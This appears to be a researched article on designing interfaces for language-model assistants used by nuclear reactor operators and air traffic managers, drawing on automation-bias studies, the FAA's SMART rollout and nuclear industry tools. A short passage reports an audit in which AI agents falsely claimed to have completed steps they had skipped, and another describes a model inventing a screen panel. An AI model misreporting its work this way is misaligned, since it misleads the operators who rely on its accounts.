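# Interface Design for Language Models in Nuclear Control Rooms and Air Traffic Control

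## Operators, language models and where the two now meet

A language model is an AI system that produces text by predicting what comes next. Staff at nuclear power plants now use language models to search technical documents, sort fault reports and draft safety paperwork. Air traffic agencies have moved more slowly. Researchers have built language-model prototypes for controllers, but the large system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced in 2026 uses another kind of AI. In both fields, the software supplies information or advice, and a trained operator (a reactor operator, air traffic controller or traffic manager) decides what to do with it.

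The interface is everything between the software's output and the operator's decision: the layout of an answer, the links to its sources, any display of uncertainty, and the checks before action. Its design matters a good deal for language models because their wrong answers are usually as well written as their right ones.

### The two workplaces

A reactor operator works in the plant's control room and monitors whether the reactor is producing heat at the intended rate and whether the plant is carrying that heat away. The readings include reactor power, the temperature, pressure and level of the cooling water, the position of the control rods, and the state of pumps and valves. Alarms go off when readings leave their normal range. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each reactor operator individually, and a senior reactor operator directs the work.

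Written procedures govern nearly all of a nuclear control room operator's work. They cover startup and shutdown, the response to each important alarm, and emergencies after a reactor trip, the rapid automatic shutdown. The technical specifications rank above these procedures. They are part of the plant's licence and set limits such as how long the reactor may run with a safety pump out of service. In an emergency, US rules permit a departure from the licence only when it is needed immediately to protect the public and no adequate action within the licence is apparent, and a senior operator must approve it. A tool that answers a question about a procedure is therefore paraphrasing a text whose exact wording and revision number can have legal force.

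Air traffic jobs differ widely in how much time they allow for decisions. A controller watches a block of airspace on a radar display and radios pilots headings, altitudes and speeds to keep them apart. In most high-altitude US airspace, aircraft must be at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict can leave the controller a minute or less to act. A traffic manager, who normally gives pilots no instructions, compares the traffic expected over the next few hours with what airports and airspace can handle, then reroutes flights, spaces them out or holds them on the ground. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford complained that no FAA facility has the whole national picture in one view. A traffic manager can often spend ten minutes checking a piece of advice, but a controller usually doesn't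 have that long.

The control loop is the set of human and technical functions that directly change the state of the plant or the traffic in real time. It includes the reactor operator, the air traffic controller and the automatic system that trips the reactor. A document search tool is outside the loop, but its answers can still affect the plant indirectly, such as when an operator reads one and closes a valve in response.

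### How a language model answers, and how it goes wrong

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Developers set the model's internal numbers by training it on very large amounts of text, then train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers. The answers it produces are often correct, but no step in this procedure checks them against the actual plant.

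Most tools for technical work use retrieval, which means they fetch documents or data and give them to the model so that it answers from them rather than from memory. In a common design, the software splits the document library into passages, and a separate embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. The embedding model also converts the user's question into a list of numbers. The software then finds the passages with the closest lists and passes them to the language model, which writes an answer with citations. Each of these steps can fail. For example, the search may miss the relevant passage, or the model may misstate a passage that the search found.

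Four kinds of error matter most in these workplaces.

- Invented facts, which the field calls hallucinations. The answer gives a valve number that does not exist, or cites a real document for a statement that the document does not contain.
- Omissions. The answer lists four of the five preconditions for a step, or drops the caution printed above it.
- Misread values. The number is real but comes from the wrong row, the wrong sensor or the wrong unit.
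- Outdated data. The answer follows a superseded revision of the procedure, or a reading from before conditions changed.

Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch, since every sentence on the screen may be true. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a critique written for the AI Now Institute, cites research which found that many widely used models overgeneralise when they summarise scientific papers. The summaries leave out limits on the papers' findings, and operating procedures consist largely of such limits.

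Outdated data was a problem before language models. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, Bedford told a House subcommittee that 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport had to divert because a storm moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed. A language model can also hide how old the data is. A weather map generally carries a time stamp, but a sentence such as "the route is clear" has one only if the tool was designed to include it.

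### Trust and its failures

Designers of such tools aim for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the tool is on the task at hand. The task matters because the same assistant may be very good at finding the right procedure but mediocre at working out why a pump is vibrating, and an operator who has learned to trust it on the first task may also trust it on the second.

Operators can over-rely on a tool by accepting its output when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting or ignoring output that is right. Under-reliance gets less attention, perhaps because it looks like caution, but an operator who dismisses a correct warning loses the benefit the tool was meant to provide.

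Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for information, and it is one route to over-reliance. It leads to errors of omission, in which the operator misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which the operator follows wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it. Suppose an assistant summarises the night's alarms and leaves out a slow fall in a tank level. A supervisor who reads only the summary and misses the fall makes an error of omission. If the assistant instead attributes the fall to a faulty sensor, a supervisor who accepts this while a second sensor shows the same fall makes an error of commission. Experiments have produced both types of error in trained professionals as well as in novices.

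### Nuclear plants: from document search towards diagnosis

Nuclear plants have taken up language models quickly. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an October 2026 IEEE Spectrum article reporting that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI for their work that year, and that most had accepted.

The most widely available product is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), from the Californian start-up Atomic Canyon. After a six-month pilot, the company announced on August 18 that plants across the North American fleet could now use it (Atomic Canyon, 2026). Atomic Canyon developed NIVA with the Electric Power Research Institute, the Nuclear Energy Institute (the industry's trade association), and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sets standards for plants and circulates lessons from past events. Constellation Energy,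 which has the largest US nuclear fleet, is an early user.

NIVA has two parts. A Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions using industry documents, which according to Nuclear Engineering International include NRC regulatory guides and technical reports from industry bodies. An Operating Experience Assistant searches by meaning and keyword for earlier events that resemble the user's problem, and the user can ask follow-up questions about the results. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, the system combines models trained on public NRC material with proprietary records, such as corrective procedures for equipment. Answers include in-text citations that staff can open and check.

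NIVA's error rate is much less clear. According to Nuclear Engineering International, field testing at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, where Atomic Canyon installed an earlier system, proved that the AI could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors or hallucinations. The article does not give an error rate or the number of questions tested. It also describes the models that the company refined there as sentence-embedding models, which rank passages but do not write text. A good result for them would show that the search works, but not that the written answers are faithful to what the search found.

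Nuclearn, an Arizona company founded in 2021 by two industry veterans, works mainly on the paperwork of running a plant. In the Spectrum article, the company reports more than 65 US partners, including many conventional plants and NuScale, a developer of small reactors. One of the main uses of its software is sorting condition reports, in which staff record any problem they find, from a crack in the sidewalk to a fault in the reactor, according to Spectrum. A plant files thousands of these reports a year, and someone has to decide how serious each one is and who should deal with it. Software that does the first sorting saves a lot of reading, but it can also classify a serious fault as trivial, and a reviewer who looks mainly at the reports marked serious will not see it. This is an error of omission in an office rather than a control room, and the number of partners does not indicate how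 often it happens.

Spectrum stressed that the Nuclearn and NIVA models report to humans and so far stay well away from plant operations, and neither can move a rod or open a valve. But the companies' announcements show their advice moving closer to the people who can. In July Nuclearn (2026) launched Equipment AI, which combines sensor data with work history, operator logs and procedures to help staff diagnose equipment trouble and manage alarms in real time. The company says the product is live at several plants and has significantly improved response time, but gives no figure. In August Nuclearn (2026) announced a collaboration with GSE Solutions, a maker of training simulators, that includes plans for "AI-assisted operator decision support". Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting assistant for NIVA and aims to begin a pilot before the end of 2026. According to Nuclear Engineering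 International, the assistant should suggest likely points of failure and lead staff through a problem step by step, with citations that engineers can check before they take physical action.

All of these products would remain outside the control loop as defined above. One person would then stand between a suggestion and a change in the plant, and how much protection that gives depends on what the person does with the suggestion.

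### Air traffic: SMART

The FAA's new system is SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that already supplied software to airline dispatchers, is building it under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. Limited use began around Washington, D.C., on September 21, 2026. On November 10, the FAA extended the system to all 22 of its air route traffic control centers, which handle aircraft between airports, according to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*.

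FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* describes SMART as predictive AI, not as a language model. SMART uses about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic and controller staffing, to forecast congestion hours, days or even weeks ahead. It then makes recommendations on routes and schedules. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* lists air traffic control communications among the inputs, so SMART may process some speech or text. The same article reports lawmakers' worry that SMART might "hallucinate", a term borrowed from language models, but a forecasting system is more likely to fail by predicting the wrong traffic or weather.

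The intended user is the traffic manager. Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the product does not automate air traffic control and that the human "is the decider". According to AVweb, FAA specialists in Washington study the system's output and send recommendations to the national command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The center passes them to individual facilities, where local managers accept or reject them. Controllers continue to separate aircraft as before. Three groups therefore see each recommendation, which is a real safeguard if each group checks something the others have not, but a weaker one if each assumes that another has done the checking.

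By November 10, the FAA credited SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights, or fewer than four a day, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. These figures describe advice that people followed, apparently with success. Judging whether traffic managers trust the system to the right degree would also require knowing how many recommendations they rejected and how many of the accepted ones turned out badly.

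Much of the political argument concerns this gap. The nationwide expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, and when Representative Hank Johnson asked Bedford on December 1 for the benchmarks that justified it, Bedford named none, according to MeriTalk. He replied that a safety officer was part of the effort, the software runs separately from the systems in towers and centers, and the FAA is validating it with airlines to help them file better routes. The FAA's accounts of the tool's purpose also differ a little. FedScoop reports that it is meant to cut delays, not to improve safety, while the FAA's *SMART One Pager* describes it as a planning layer that helps controllers keep aircraft apart.

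The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART", and it therefore declined to judge the system's effect on controllers. In an October 9 letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), lawmakers wrote that some frontline safety workers had learned of the rollout only days ahead, or not at all. If that is right, those workers had no basis for trusting or doubting the system on the first day, because they could not have known which kinds of forecast it gets right.

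### Is paperwork a low-risk use?

Companies and laboratories that bring language models into the nuclear industry have mostly started with documents, on the view that a draft can't hurt anyone until an expert has approved it. The US Department of Energy says reactor licensing involves rounds of manual review and minor clerical adjustments that can take years, and presents AI as a way to shorten them. Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at the Idaho National Laboratory, argued for expert review in Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026). Harter uses AI daily and estimates that it gets a user 70 to 90% of the way, after which the expert has to examine the result because "ultimately, you are responsible". Harter argues that the time saved on drafting goes into developing and testing safety measures.

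Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the documents are a by-product of safety reasoning, so producing them is not clerical work. A company that wants to run a reactor has to work out what could go wrong, compare ways of preventing it, and explain why the chosen design is safe. The file records that reasoning, and if a model writes it, the company may have the record without gaining the understanding. They add that a model can produce text that looks compliant but contains subtle errors, omissions and misreadings of dose limits, and that automation bias makes such text hard for even an expert to review. They predict that reviewing it properly would take longer than writing it.

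Some of their evidence is dated. They cite a test of short factual questions on which OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude scored below 50%, but these were 2024 models answering from memory without retrieval, and the test's makers had chosen the questions for their difficulty. The prediction about time relies on a trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. That trial used tools from early 2025, and its subjects were not nuclear engineers.

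The argument about review does not depend on those numbers, and better models may strengthen it. An expert who knows that a draft is 80% right reads it expecting mistakes, but one who has approved fifty clean drafts in a row probably reads the next one faster. Reviewers also can't tell from Harter's percentage where the remaining 10 to 30% lies, and an ordinary draft doesn't mark it. Guerra and Khlaaf quote a 2025 NASA report on AI-written safety arguments, which warns that automation changes the human's role in a way that "might set the human up to fail". The same report found no studies that measured how automation affects people's performance in supervising such work, or what the different methods cost. Neither the industry nor its critics therefore have direct evidence of whether expert review catches the errors.

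The stage at which an engineer uses the model seems to matter more than whether the model only produces documents. An engineer who has already done the safety analysis and asks a model to put it in the required format can recognise a wrong sentence, while one who first sees the analysis in the model's draft has much less to compare it with. Khlaaf's criticism also covers plant operation. Speaking to 404 Media, Khlaaf objected to US plans that pair AI-generated safety analysis with an aspiration to less than 5% human intervention in normal operation, and called the combination a concerted effort to move away from human involvement.

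### The design problem

An assistant is useless if operators distrust it so much that they redo its work or stop opening it, but it is dangerous if they never doubt it, because they will then miss the errors they were supposed to catch. Making the model more accurate helps with the first problem and can worsen the second. Suppose a control room crew asks 25 questions a day of an assistant that is right 98% of the time. On average, the crew gets one wrong answer every two days, among 49 correct ones that look the same and sound just as confident. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes does not help the crew find the wrong answer, because the notice appears beside all fifty. The crew needs an on-screen sign that distinguishes wrong answers from correct ones and is quick enough to read that they will still look at it on the fiftieth question.

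## Why experts accept wrong advice or ignore right advice

Experts usually stop checking a tool gradually, and for sensible reasons, rather than deciding to trust it blindly. Suppose a control room supervisor gets a new assistant. For the first few answers, the supervisor opens the cited procedure and finds that the assistant was right. Each check takes a couple of minutes and changes nothing, so the supervisor starts checking only the answers that look odd, and on a busy shift checks none. Then the assistant gives a wrong answer that doesn't look odd. The supervisor acts on it and, unless something visibly goes wrong in the plant, never discovers the error and continues to skip checks.

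Supervisors lose the habit of checking sooner when a tool is more accurate, because their checks find errors less often. If an assistant is right 98% of the time and a check catches nine in ten errors, the supervisor finds an error about once in 55 checks. At 99.8% accuracy, the supervisor finds one about once in 555. The remaining errors are probably also harder to see, because developers and earlier users have already found the obvious ones.

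This can offset much of the improvement, as a hypothetical example shows. Users of a tool that makes ten errors in 100 answers expect mistakes and catch eight, so they miss two. The developers then cut the errors to two in 100, but the users become less careful and catch only a quarter of them, so they miss 1.5 on average. The tool makes 80% fewer errors, but its users miss only 25% fewer.

How much people rely on a tool can also differ from how much they trust it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour, whatever the user's attitude to the tool. Someone who doubts an answer may still accept it to save time or effort. The paper argues that language models make over-reliance easier because users tend to assume polished answers are reliable. Operators learn to recognise a failed sensor,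 which often reads zero or stops moving, but a false sentence has no such sign of failure.

### Pilots and a false engine fire

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised airliners fly simulated flights in which they could make errors of omission and commission. The displays were much like those of a Boeing 747-400, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). During preparation, the experimenters reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire. When the alerting system showed a false fire message, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine.

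The pilots who shut down an engine because of a false alert did not think of themselves as people who would. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reports that they had said beforehand that they would not do it, while Aviation Today mentions a questionnaire after the flight instead. Either way, asking operators how they would handle a doubtful message is a poor way to predict what they will do. Caution may explain some of the pilots' obedience, though, since a fire is urgent and an airliner can fly with one engine out.

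Experiments with students help separate the explanations. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a simulation in which 80 undergraduates tracked a target, watched gauges and marked points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

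These students underrated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They also did better overall than the students without it, with about 89 correct responses in 100 compared with 84, so a manager who looked only at the total would have called the aid a success.

To test whether the students had discounted the gauges or never looked at them, Skitka used written scenarios that put both sources in front of the reader. In one, 61 students imagined being the shift supervisor at a nuclear plant. The computer reported an overheating core while the gauges showed nothing wrong, or the other way round, and the students knew how reliable each source was. They showed no general preference for the computer. They tended to follow whichever source called for a shutdown, especially when waiting might release radioactivity. Skitka concludes that people act on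 wrong instructions mainly because they don't look at the other evidence. This is encouraging, because a designer can move a gauge reading next to the advice more easily than change someone's opinion of computers. But unlike a real supervisor, the students had no other work and no time pressure.

In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The pairs followed as many wrong instructions and missed as many unannounced events as the students working alone. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no difference, nor did printing "Verify" beside each one. Teaching students about these two kinds of error lowered the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they still missed as many unannounced events. Licensed crews have formal roles and train together for years, so they may well do better than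 pairs of students who have just met.

### Doctors given faulty advice

Most controlled experiments with AI advice come from medicine. Stein reports a randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which clinicians across 13 US states diagnosed hospital patients from short case descriptions. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while advice from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

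That loss is about three or four times the gain, but such a tool can still help on average. On these figures, clinicians would break even if accurate advice outnumbered biased advice by between 2.6 and 3.9 to one, and most working tools do far better than that. However, an average counts every error equally, and in a control room one decision spoiled by bad advice can matter more than a hundred small improvements.

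Adding an explanation to the biased advice did not produce a statistically significant improvement in the clinicians' accuracy, which was still 9.1 points below baseline. The explanations in that trial were highlighted regions of medical images, so the result may not hold for written reasons. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that visual or written explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation from the model that made the mistake is not independent evidence about the condition of a patient or a pump.

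*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group whose recommendations had no planted errors scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the second group.

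The averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If both groups of doctors did equally well on the cases without errors, the loss on the other three was about twice the reported average. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the advice. The researchers inserted the errors deliberately, so a more capable model would not change the result much. The trial cannot show how much the training helped, because every participant had received it.

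Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong, and on those, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers. The design fits the pattern of people checking less after early success, but every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, so we don't know how they would have done without them.

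*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, however, found little sign that doctors copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, and there was no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying in ordinary work, but weaker evidence about what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong, because the researchers did not plant errors.

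A control room's safety case should not rely directly on the percentages from the vignette studies. Dratsch's readers saw wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases, and the doctors in the Pakistan trial saw them in half of their cases. A plant would not keep using a tool that was wrong so often. Frequent errors lower the average, but they also give people more chances to notice that something is wrong, so operators using a much better tool might miss a larger share of its mistakes.

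### What months of review do to reviewers

Nearly all of these experiments lasted minutes or hours. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, a US research organisation, asks what happens to people who review nuclear risk assessments with AI help for months or years.

Slow review protects against some errors. Reviewers who don't have to decide within the next minute rely less on snap judgments. Several people usually examine the same submission, so a later reviewer may catch what an earlier one missed, and each must justify their conclusions in writing, which forces them to engage with the evidence to some extent. But Stein adds that these safeguards help only as long as reviewers still reason for themselves. A written justification that repeats the AI's reasoning doesn't provide an independent check.

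The risks build up slowly. Reviewers get used to a tool that is usually right and begin to assume that no problem exists when it flags nothing. Because submissions are long, they leave the tedious work of checking for completeness to the tool. Over time they lose the skill to do that work by hand, and can no longer judge whether the tool has done it properly. Responsibility can also become so widely shared that nobody takes it. If three reviewers each catch half of the errors independently, one error in eight survives, but half survive if the second and third reviewers assume that the first has checked.

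Stein also cites a case from 2003, when US Patriot missile crews in Iraq fired on two friendly aircraft that the system had classified as threats, killing three people. A later analysis traced the crews' unwarranted trust in the system partly to training that had not stressed independent verification. Stein therefore wants a named person to be accountable for each judgment, and cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, while merely following a procedure gave less protection. Stein also proposes regular practice without the AI and a reviewer who forms a view before seeing its output.

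Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear review is limited because AI-assisted review is still new there. The claims about habituation and lost skill over years are plausible, but they extend findings from much shorter and faster tasks. A regulator could test them with little effort by tracking how often reviewers change the AI's findings. A falling rate could mean that the tool has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking, and the regulator could plant errors to help tell which.

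### When operators ignore good advice

False alarms are the most common cause of under-reliance. Suppose an assistant screens 10,000 sensor records a month, ten of which show a real fault. It flags nine of those ten, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the healthy records, or about 200. An operator who opens a flagged record finds a real fault about one time in 23, and one who dismisses every flag unread is right about 96% of the time. The operator's experience justifies distrusting the flags, but ignoring them all means missing nine real faults a month. The designers have to cut the false flags or rank the flags so that the most likely faults come first, because lecturing the crew about vigilance won't fix the problem.

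A single visible mistake can have a similar effect. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people ignore accurate recommendations or avoid a system altogether. Ibrahim and colleagues list past errors among the causes of such distrust, along with overconfidence in one's own ability and general discomfort with automation. Whether one error justifies the reaction depends on the kind of error. If an assistant confuses two pressure units, the operator has good reason to check every pressure it reports, but little reason to stop using it to find procedures.

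Chatbot users differ in how they react to invented answers. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about such answers from ChatGPT. About half said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Some of those reporting a large loss first learned of the problem from an example in the survey. Others said they trusted the tool for everyday questions and doubted it on important ones, which is roughly what a designer would hope for. These are self-reports about everyday use, and the pilots' experience with the fire message is a reason not to rely on self-reports too heavily.

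Ignoring good advice does as much harm as following bad advice if the resulting decision is equally wrong. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues had doctors work through case vignettes with or without access to GPT-4. Access did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had access therefore missed most of the benefit it could have provided.

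The doctors may have been stubborn, but *Tool to Teammate*, a later trial prompted by this result, gives another proposed explanation, which is that they lacked skill in prompting the model. If so, some of them may never have seen the good advice. A different workflow gave a better result in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, where 50 doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain, proposed a plan, and then worked with GPT-4. Stein reports that accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for one version of the patient and from 63% to 80% for the other. Doctors do change their minds when they have a definite decision to compare with the advice, though some of the gain may have come from thinking about the case a second time.

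The benefit of advice also depends on who receives it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions significantly helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not improve specialists' performance. A senior reactor operator who rarely opens the assistant may be relying on it too little, or may have little to gain from it.

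### Two measures of appropriate reliance

An overall accuracy score mixes the two failures together. To separate them, a tester has the operator decide first, then shows the advice, then records the final decision. Two shares matter:

- Of the cases where the operator was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the operator switched to the right answer. A low share means under-reliance.
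- Of the cases where the operator was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the operator kept the right answer. A low share means over-reliance.

Suppose a team tests two screen designs, A and B, on the same 400 invented cases. The operators' first answers are right in 300 cases (75%), and the advice is right in 360 (90%).

| First decision | Advice | Cases | Right at the end, design A | Right at the end, design B |
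|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 270 | 270 | 270 |
| Wrong | Right | 90 | 63 (70%) | 54 (60%) |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 12 (40%) | 21 (70%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 400 | 345 | 345 |

Both designs raise accuracy from 75% to about 86%, so total accuracy doesn't distinguish them. With A, however, operators abandon 18 correct decisions because of the tool's advice, compared with nine with B. But B also leaves more initial mistakes uncorrected. Of the 90 that right advice could have corrected, 36 remain with B and 27 with A. B is the better choice for a plant where a wrong action on a healthy system is a greater concern than a missed improvement.

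The table also shows why testers need both measures. Operators who followed all the advice would get 360 answers right, more than under either design, but would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second. For operators who ignored all the advice, those two scores would be reversed.

Experts can often abandon right answers for wrong advice even when this happens in a small share of all cases. Stein cites clinical studies in which 6 to 11% of cases went from right to wrong after automated advice. In design A, this happened in only 4.5% of all cases, but operators followed the advice in 60% of the cases where they were right and the advice was wrong.

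The method has limits. Making people commit to a decision before they see the advice can change how they treat it. The method also misses many errors of omission, because an operator who reads only a summary never forms a first decision about what it left out. And as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a language model's answer can be partly correct, so testers may have to score it statement by statement.

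### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can check everything, and an operator who tried would have little use for the tool. A simple rule says that a check pays when

chance of error × chance that the check finds it × loss if the error gets through > cost of the check.

The first example is a slow task, in which a maintenance planner asks the assistant how long a safety pump may stay out of service. Suppose the answer is wrong 2% of the time, opening the cited page exposes nine errors in ten, and exceeding the limit would take up 500 hours (30,000 minutes) of staff time. The check takes five minutes and saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × 30,000 = 540 minutes. Even if only one answer in a thousand were wrong, it would save 27 minutes. The planner should open the page every time, although at the 2% error rate about 54 checks in 55 will find no error and seem like a waste.

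Suppose an air traffic controller has two converging aircraft and a tool that suggests a heading. Suppose again that the tool is wrong 2% of the time, that a hurried 20-second check catches half of the errors, and that every uncaught error leaves the aircraft too close together. The check prevents one such loss of separation per 100 uses. But if the 20-second delay causes three per 100 uses because the aircraft no longer have enough room to turn, the controller is better off not checking.

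The controller still shouldn't accept the heading unchecked, because it would bring the aircraft too close together in two cases out of 100, which no air traffic agency would tolerate. A tool with these numbers shouldn't be used to separate aircraft. The rule compares only checking with accepting, but the controller can also disregard the tool and separate the aircraft as usual.

Operators won't do these calculations at work, and after a long run of right answers the chance of error feels close to zero, even if it isn't. Designers can do the calculations in advance, and what they control most directly is how long the check takes. If the screen let the controller make the same check in two seconds, and the risk from waiting shrank in proportion, the check would be worth making whenever the tool was wrong more than 0.6% of the time, compared with 6% before.

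## Linking every value and statement to its source

An operator can check a language model's answer in two seconds only if the screen already shows the sensor reading, document or record behind each statement. The software has to track these sources while it builds the answer, because a finished paragraph that mixes six readings and two procedures doesn't show which words came from which source.

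### From a question to an answer

Suppose a reactor operator types, "Is steam generator B within its level limit?" A steam generator is a heat exchanger in which hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. The reactor loses part of its cooling if the level falls too low, and water can get into the steam lines if it rises too high. To answer the operator, the software has to get five steps right.

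The model first has to interpret the question. "Limit" could mean the level that sets off an alarm, the level that trips the reactor, the band in the current procedure, or a limit in the technical specifications. A model that silently picks one may correctly answer a question the operator didn't ask. The screen should show the full question as the model interpreted it, for example "Unit 1, steam generator B, level compared with the low-level trip", and let the operator change any part of it. This matters even more when a controller speaks the question, because transcription adds errors.

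The software then chooses a sensor. Several instruments usually measure the level in the same steam generator, some over a narrow range and some over a wide one, so 50% represents a different water height on each scale. The screen should name the instrument and its range. It should also show what the neighbouring instruments read, because an instrument whose reading is inconsistent with the others may have failed.

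A displayed value may be ten minutes old, in the wrong unit, or from a sensor that the plant computer has already marked as faulty. The screen should therefore show the unit, the time of the reading and the validity of the signal. Even these can mislead, because a stuck sensor may send the same number every second with a fresh time stamp. A small trend line helps operators notice this.

Finding the limit requires the right document, in the revision now in force, and any conditions on the limit, because many limits apply only in certain operating modes. The screen should show the document's title, revision and page, and the exact sentence that sets the limit.

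Last, the model writes the answer, and at this point it can still swap two digits, write "above" for "below" or drop a condition.

If each of the five steps succeeds 99% of the time and the failures are independent, all five succeed in 0.99⁵, or about 95%, of answers. A link to the document that states the limit helps the operator catch an error in the fourth step and perhaps the fifth, but it won't show that the software read the wrong sensor.

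AI agents often make errors on the way to an answer. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) audited runs in which agents on six model configurations worked through 42 industrial tasks, such as retrieving sensor data or writing a work order. Human reviewers found at least one hallucination in 153 of 224 runs (68.3%), counting skipped steps and faulty logic as well as invented facts. Steps that the agent skipped, reordered or falsely claimed to have completed made up 38.5% of the identified failures. None of the runs took place in a control room, and 68.3% is not the rate of wrong final answers, since a run can contain a bad step and still end correctly. The audit is still a good reason to show the operator more than the final answer.

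### Let the plant's data system supply the numbers

The designer's main choice is whether the numbers pass through the language model. In a simple design, the software pastes the readings into the model's input, and the model repeats them in its answer. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes such a system, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o received current measurements and the predictions of a digital twin (a computer model that runs alongside the equipment) and wrote guidance for the operator. In a validation case study, GPT-4o's responses favoured gradual changes and requested more information when the situation was ambiguous. This caution is useful, but any number the model repeats is still generated text, and its appearance doesn't show whether the model copied it correctly.

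In the safer design, the model never types a reading. It returns the name of the sensor it wants, and ordinary software fetches the value and displays it with its unit, time and validity. The same software compares the reading with the limit, which is simple subtraction. The model writes only the words around the numbers. With invented values, the operator's screen might look like this:

| On the screen | Content | Supplied by |
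|---|---|---|
| Level, steam generator B, narrow range, channel 2 | 48%, signal good, 14:32:07 | Plant data system |
| Channels 1 and 3 | 47%, 49% | Plant data system |
| Low-level trip | 30%, document title, revision 14, page 6 | Document system |
| Margin | 18 percentage points | Calculation |
| Explanation | "The level is above the trip point. All three channels agree." | Language model |

A language model that reads numbers from a screen can misread them, as Idaho National Laboratory's tests of VIPER show. VIPER diagnoses trouble in the pumps that bring river water to the condenser at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. Statistical models make the diagnosis, and a help tab uses language models to explain it. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which a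 model that can read images described a screenshot of the program. The model copied most of the values in the table correctly, including a motor current of 242.29 amps. But it put the peak of a graph at about 12 when the true value was about 14, and it expanded DT, which stands for differential temperature, as "Decision Tree". The researchers had asked about seven numbered areas. The model missed one and made up an "Additional Information" panel, so its description still listed seven.

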